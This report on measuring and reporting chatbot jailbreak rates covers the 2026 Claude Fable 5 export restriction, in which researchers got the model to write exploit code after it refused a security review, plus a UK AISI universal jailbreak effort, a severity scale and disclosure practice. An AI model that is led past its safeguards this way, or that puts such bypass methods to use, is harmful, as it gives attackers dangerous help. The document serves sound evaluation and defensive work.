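Which view is more accurate depends on the harm. When a single answer can hurt the user, as with advice on self-harm, few other steps are needed for harm to occur, so the rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests is quite close to the risk. When the project needs months of physical work, a bypass rate alone probably exaggerates the risk from an average attacker, but it is little help in estimating the risk from the rare capable one.

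Slow projects also give companies time to react. Using example settings, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the yearly risk took three months to pass their threshold. A company that fixed the jailbreak within a month would have avoided most of the increase. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is much weaker for attacks that need only a few answers, because the harm could be complete before the company noticed.

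### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted a leading model largely because of one red-team finding. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials by phone on June 11 that its researchers had bypassed Fable's guardrails. At least five other companies contacted the government that evening or the next morning.

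On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those working at Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit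 a flaw.

Whether this was a bypass depends on how the term is defined. Anthropic had set its filters to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it places Amazon's result within that margin. The guardrail therefore failed to stop something it was supposed to stop, even if the answer was not dangerous. Moussouris denies that it was a bypass, because defenders need this kind of help. She also told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that the researchers had been trying to get around Fable's guardrails.

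Anthropic's main argument was about uplift. The company found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. In its June 12 statement, it warned that recalling models over such narrow findings would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

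Officials gave more weight to who might use the method and how much damage they could do. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* makes the stronger claim that the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's description of Amazon's report both contradict that claim.

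The government may have had other evidence. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had demanded a shutdown within 90 minutes without giving details. This dispute matters for the risk because a jailbreak is more dangerous if the company is slow to fix it.

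On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better case about Amazon's finding. If a small, older model can produce the same result, the bypass itself adds almost nothing to what an attacker can already do. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. Because the researchers used known and planted flaws, their results can't show whether the same method would have helped Fable find harder flaws that weaker models would miss. Much of the public account also comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose to consult.

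A separate finding gave more reason for concern. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies of UK AISI, who wrote that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours the team had a method that drew malicious answers to single questions, and two days later it sometimes worked for tasks with several steps. A method that works on many requests could expose abilities that Amazon's narrow test did not reach. It is unclear whether the finding influenced the government.

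Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also causes more false refusals of harmless coding requests. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposes to score four things:

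- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to use;
- how easily attackers can find it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have scored highly, but it would score 0 today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

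The scale covers more of the risk chain than a bypass rate does, but it leaves out how many people would try a jailbreak and whether they would act on the answers. It also compares a jailbreak with existing tools, including other companies' models. If several models can give the same dangerous help, jailbreaking any one of them adds little, so every company could give jailbreaks of its own model a low score while attackers still got the help.

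## How bypass rates should be reported

Most people who read a bypass rate took no part in the test, so they can interpret the rate only if the testers explain how they got it. Ten pieces of information matter most.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Exact model, version, test dates and interface | Companies change models and filters without changing a product's name. |
| The requests, their source and the policy they break | The rate applies only to requests like those in the test. |
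| Attempts per request and the stopping rule | Extra attempts raise the rate even if the product stays the same. |
| The testers' skill, budget and inside information | An expert with the company's help will usually succeed more often than an ordinary user. |
| The judge, its written rule and its error rates | A judge's mistakes can create a difference between products or hide one. |
| What the percentage counts | Responses, conversations and requests can give three rates from the same data. |
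| The rate for the same requests without an attack | Models answer some forbidden requests when users simply ask. |
| The false refusal rate | A product can avoid bypasses by refusing nearly everything. |
| The margin of error and any discarded tests | Chance can produce large differences in a small test, and discarding results can bias the rate. |
| Who paid for the test and what they sell | Some testers profit from a high rate and others from a low one. |

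### Recommendations from two studies

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for anyone who wants to compare rates:

1. Define what the test measures, including which responses count as successes, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker may know, spend and do.
2. Make sure that the quantities being compared are of the same kind.
3. Check that answering each request would really meet the definition of success.
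4. Measure the judge's errors separately for each product and each attack, and correct for them if they differ.

They explain the second point with a medical trial. It would be a mistake to judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among patients who took it with three-year survival among those who didn't. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate is the same kind of mistake, but it is harder to notice because both numbers are called "attack success rate".

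The definition of a failure should be relevant to safety as well as precise. If testers defined a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus", every judge would agree on the count, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

The fourth recommendation covers attacks as well as products because some attacks cause the judge to make errors. An attack that adds a string of nonsense to a request may produce a rambling, invented answer. Common judges tend to mistake such answers for real help, which makes the attack look more effective than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each model separately.

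Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping more records: every prompt and response in order, failed calls, retries, and the scores that caused a search to stop. The control without an attack should get as many tries as the attack. If possible, the model that makes the final judgments should be different from the one that guided the attack, since a search can find answers that score well with one judge without being useful to anyone.

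Nguyen and colleagues also warn against combining everything into a single score. They would report separately how far the model complied, how harmful the answer was, what resources the attack required and how much the result depended on the settings. They recommend plotting the bypass rate against the number of attempts, so that readers can see the first-try rate and how much further attempts add to it.

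Their own study does not meet every item on this list. They did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results varied, and they do not specify some details of how responses reached the judges. They therefore describe the differences they observed without claiming statistical significance. Other small teams could also disclose what is missing from their records and make weaker claims.

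Complete records matter because testers often can't correct a bypass rate later without them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because existing logs lacked the detail to recalculate earlier results.

### Averages and discarded tests

An average can hide a serious weakness in one category. In the Canadian audit by Steel and colleagues, attacks on Claude's consumer app succeeded in 4 of 60 conversations, or 7%. All four were among the six conversations about making intimate images of someone without consent, so the rate was 67% in that category and zero in the other five.

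Even the average depends on how the testers combine the categories. The audit got 7% by weighting its ten target behaviours equally, but would have got 11% by weighting its six categories equally. Neither choice is wrong, but readers need to know which one the testers made. They also need the counts, because six conversations are too few for a precise rate. Steel and colleagues add that the successful answers in this category mostly pointed to tools and were of limited practical use.

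Discarding tests can also change a bypass rate. Only about 58% of the audit's attempted attacks produced a usable conversation. The team discarded the rest because the attacking model had written in the wrong language, refused to write a prompt or revealed that it was running a test. Excluding these attempts was reasonable because the faults were in the attack, not the chatbots.

But a conversation that lasts 20 turns gives the attacking model more chances to make such a mistake than one that succeeds on the second turn. Discarding faulty conversations could therefore remove more failed attacks than successful ones and push the bypass rate up. Steel and colleagues disclose the 58%, but to estimate the size of this effect, readers would also need to know how many conversations were discarded for each product and how long those conversations lasted.

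### Official guidance and shared benchmarks

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to publish guidance on testing AI, but most of it doesn't directly address bypass rates. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 for technical staff who test language models. The draft covers choosing and running a benchmark, then analysing and reporting the results. Much of this should apply to tests that use a fixed list of forbidden requests, but the draft doesn't deal with people who change their approach after each refusal.

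The best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red teaming and all other tests of safeguards, even simple automated tests of refusals. It also excludes the interpretation of results.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST (2026) recommend a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and separates the sources of variation in the results. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Forbidden requests also vary greatly in difficulty, so the approach could suit bypass tests, but the three benchmarks contained no attacks.

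Two NIST drafts from November 2026 are more relevant. NIST (2026) proposes a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, including terms for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If testers adopted it, readers could more easily tell whether two studies had assumed the same kind of attacker. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people. ("SI" is NIST's abbreviation for "super intelligence".)

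Industry has tried to make results comparable by using shared tests. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard and uses 12,000 hidden prompts for official results, so that developers can't train their models on them. But because the prompts are hidden, outsiders can't check whether each one is really forbidden.

AILuminate grades a system on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing it with reference models. A buyer can understand a grade more easily than a percentage, but can't use it to work out how often the system fails. "Good" would also mean something different if MLCommons changed the reference models.

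In October 2025, MLCommons added a trial version of its benchmark that measures how far a system's safety score falls under jailbreak attacks. This measure includes a no-attack control, which many studies lack. The starting rate should be reported alongside the fall, because a product whose rate of harmful answers rises from 2% to 22% has the same 20-point gap as one whose rate rises from 30% to 50%.

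### What companies and auditors publish

Companies report most of their own tests in system cards. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses which safeguards were off and where the biology prompts came from. But it doesn't publish the prompts, so outsiders can't check which requests it considers severe.

Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes two items from the checklist that many reports lack. It gives refusal rates for harmless requests, with margins of error, next to the results for harmful ones. It also reports how often repeated attempts succeed in a test of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. The attacks succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, 34% with ten and 63% with 100, so the first figure alone would badly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps most of its test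 prompts private.

A system card may still leave out the filters that protect the finished product. Steel and colleagues looked for information about these filters for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Google and Meta have both released filters for other developers to use, but neither discloses whether its own chatbot uses them. Anthropic was the exception. It states that it runs its classifiers on its deployed product and reports how they affect ordinary refusals. None of the four companies publishes data on incidents in its consumer product.

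The Canadian audit does well on the checklist. It gives the dates, the interfaces, the ten target behaviours, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. It also identifies the attacking model and the judge, along with their temperature settings. For consumer apps that switched between models, it reports how often each model appeared. Gemini's app, for instance, used 3.5 Flash 60% of the time and the lighter 3.1 Flash Lite 40%.

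Steel and colleagues also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because they used Claude, one of the products under test, to help write their code and report. They reduced the risk of bias by using a judge from a company whose products they were not auditing and by checking the code and text themselves.

The audit gives no measured error rate for the judge, no false refusal rate and no control in which a user asks directly for the forbidden help. Steel and colleagues defend their focus on harmful answers by arguing that companies lose customers when their chatbots refuse too much, whereas a person harmed by a chatbot is rarely a lost customer.

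That is a good reason to study bypasses first, but a comparison of products still needs a false refusal rate. Without one, readers can't tell how many harmless requests Meta AI refuses in keeping its bypass rate low.

### Telling the company and publishing the method

Testers who find a bypass usually have good reason to tell the company before they tell the public. The company can repair the product before others copy the attack, and it can point out mistakes in the test. The main drawback is delayed publication. By the time GAO published its spring results in November, all four companies had already changed their products.

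Early notice can also make a result impossible to repeat, so testers should finish the measurement and save the full record before they contact the company. They can agree on a publication date when they make contact, so the company can't delay bad news indefinitely.

Researchers who find a software flaw often give the company 90 days to fix it. A chatbot company can sometimes block a particular attack in days, so a shorter period may be enough for a simple repair. A universal jailbreak that exposes dangerous abilities may justify a longer period.

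Publishing a list of forbidden requests is usually much less dangerous than publishing the prompts that got models to answer them. Nguyen and colleagues printed all 50 of their requests, which came from an older public set. Steel and colleagues described their ten target behaviours and printed excerpts from conversations about self-harm, but removed doses and other dangerous figures. Readers of either paper can judge whether the requests were reasonable without getting the forbidden help.

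When a recent attack still works, testers can publish its broad class, the number of attempts and the results, and give the exact prompts only to the company and vetted researchers. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. If the testers release the file a year later, anyone can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed.

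Offering access on request is less useful if the material differs from what the testers used. NewsGuard has given researchers newer false claims and prompts so that they can look for the same weaknesses. Researchers can use these to test whether chatbots still repeat false claims, but to check whether NewsGuard calculated its original rate correctly, they need the original prompts, the responses and the coding rules.

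### Naming the products

GAO named the four chatbots it tested but identified them only by letter in the detailed results. Since all four failed, the letters hide only details such as which chatbot helped with explosives and which with the electrical grid.

Labeling the products with letters instead of names makes the companies less accountable. A customer can't ask a company about its result, and another team can't check whether the product behind a particular letter has improved. But names would have encouraged readers to rank the products, and one test of each isn't enough to support a ranking.

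NewsGuard leaves names out of its results because it considers the problem industry-wide. It compares naming a "worst offender" to singling out one social media company for faults common to all of them. It says it may start publishing individual scores as chatbots become widely used consumer products. They have arguably reached that point, since ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to a figure that Steel and colleagues quote.

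Steel's team and FAR.AI both name the products they test. When testers publish only an average, the companies that did well get no credit and the others feel little pressure to improve.

Testers who have enough data to compare products should name them. Names could help attackers choose the weakest product, but attackers can compare a few chatbots themselves in an afternoon, and they still have to find an attack that works. Withholding working prompts protects the public more than withholding product names. Testers who have tested each product only once or twice should make clear that their results are not a ranking.

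### Permission to test

Independent testers often have to break a company's terms of service, which generally forbid attempts to get around safeguards, whatever the motive. The company can close the account of anyone who tries. Steel and colleagues also describe the phone checks, device tracking and tests of user behaviour that stop testers from opening a fresh account for every conversation.

Such restrictions also affect the published rates. A researcher who fears losing an account may avoid the most serious requests, stop early or keep quiet about how the test worked. Published work may then come mainly from people the companies trust. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given US and British government researchers access to its models at different stages of development and to the filters that detect jailbreaks. This access helps them find weaknesses, but most academics and journalists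 do not have it.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also agree not to close those people's accounts for testing. The second protection matters because a promise not to sue does little to help a researcher who loses access halfway through a study.

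Companies cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker who claims to be one. They could ask testers to register first, but they would then know which accounts to watch, and a covert test like GAO's would lose its value. A university or another independent body could solve part of this problem by approving the study and withholding the testers' names from the company until it ends. If the company suspended an account during the study, the testers would record the suspension as a finding, and the company would restore the account later.

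### Legal duties to test and report

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to evaluate their models, report the results to the EU's AI Office and give some independent evaluators access. They also agree not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. This safe harbour does little for someone who tests without the company's knowledge.

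California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Neither law sets a standard way to calculate a bypass rate, so two companies can both comply and still publish results that aren't comparable. The laws also focus on the most severe risks, so they leave out much of what the Canadian audit tested.

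Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would cover more everyday harms. Steel and colleagues write that it would place chatbot companies under an independent regulator and require them to assess risks and be more transparent. They argue that the regulator should audit products repeatedly, because a product that passes once may fail after its next update.

A regulator could make bypass rates easier to compare by requiring companies to report the items in the checklist. Setting a maximum rate would be riskier, because companies could meet it by training on the official test requests or by refusing more permitted requests. Either would lower the reported rate without much benefit to the public.

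### Retesting after a product changes

A bypass rate describes a product as it was during the test. The company may later replace the model, adjust a filter or change which users get which version, often without announcing it. NIST (2026) presents a mathematical proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, which one round of testing before release can't replace.

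To find out whether an update made a product safer, testers should change only the product and keep the same requests, languages, type of account, number of attempts, stopping rule, and versions of the attacking model and the judge. If the old judge is no longer available, they can have the new one grade the saved responses from the first test as well. Without this regrading, the bypass rate could fall only because the new judge counts fewer responses as bypasses.

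Steel's team compared the two Gemini versions in the Canadian audit, keeping the targets, languages, attacking model and judge the same. The overall bypass rate rose by only 4 percentage points, but it rose from 57% to 77% in English and fell from 60% to 47% in French.

With 60 conversations per version, the 4-point overall rise has a margin of error of about 18 points. The 20-point rise in English has a margin of about 23 points, because each figure comes from only 30 conversations. The retest was well designed, but it could have distinguished only a very large change from chance. Testers would need about 290 independent conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the bypass rate from 30% to 20%.

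When an old test is repeated, a lower bypass rate could mean that the company had seen the attacks and fixed little beyond them. Testers should therefore add a second set of new attacks, made in the same way and with the same budget as the originals. If the bypass rate falls on both sets, the product has probably become harder to attack, but if it falls only on the old set, the company has probably just patched the attacks it knew about.

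Testers should also run the new attacks on the old version if it is still available. Developers often keep an earlier model on the API for a while after removing it from the consumer app. Testing both versions in the same week removes doubt about whether the attackers improved between tests.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose that a news site publishes the headline "Chatbot X fails 80% of safety tests". The company behind the test sells safety filters. In the first week of November 2026, its staff tested the free web version of Chatbot X on 50 requests about fraud and hacking that the provider's policy forbids. An automated attacker held five conversations about each request, for a total of 250. The results were:

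- A language model judged that 90 conversations had produced forbidden help, and these covered 40 of the 50 requests. This is the source of the 80%.
- Two people reread the 90 conversations and rejected 12 because the answers were too vague to help anyone. Five requests had no other success, which left 78 conversations and 35 requests.
- The testers also sent each request five times without an attack and checked the answers in the same way. They got forbidden help with 10 of the 50.
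- Chatbot X refused 4 of 50 permitted requests on the same subjects.

A headline that these data support is "Automated attack got Chatbot X to help with 35 of 50 fraud and hacking requests". The article could then begin:

> Testers from a company that sells safety filters tried to get forbidden help with fraud and hacking from the free web version of Chatbot X. Using up to five automated conversations per request, they succeeded on 35 of 50 requests (70%). About 31% of individual conversations succeeded. When the testers asked directly, also up to five times per request, they got help with 10 of the 50. The chatbot wrongly refused 4 of 50 permitted requests.

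The new version replaces "safety tests" with the two subjects the testers covered, since they didn't test self-harm or weapons. It also replaces "fails" with a description of what happened and corrects the 80% for the judge's false positives. The true count could be higher than 35, because the judge may have missed some bypasses in the other 160 conversations, which the testers didn't reread.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim that a headline about bypass rates can conflate. "The attack worked on 35 of 50 requests" only describes the test. "It would work on about 70% of similar requests" is an inference, with a 95% interval of 56% to 81%, and it holds only if the 50 requests are a fair sample of what the policy forbids on the subjects tested. "Chatbot X is unsafe" is a value judgment, and defending it requires evidence about how much harm the answers could do and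 how much bypassing is too much.
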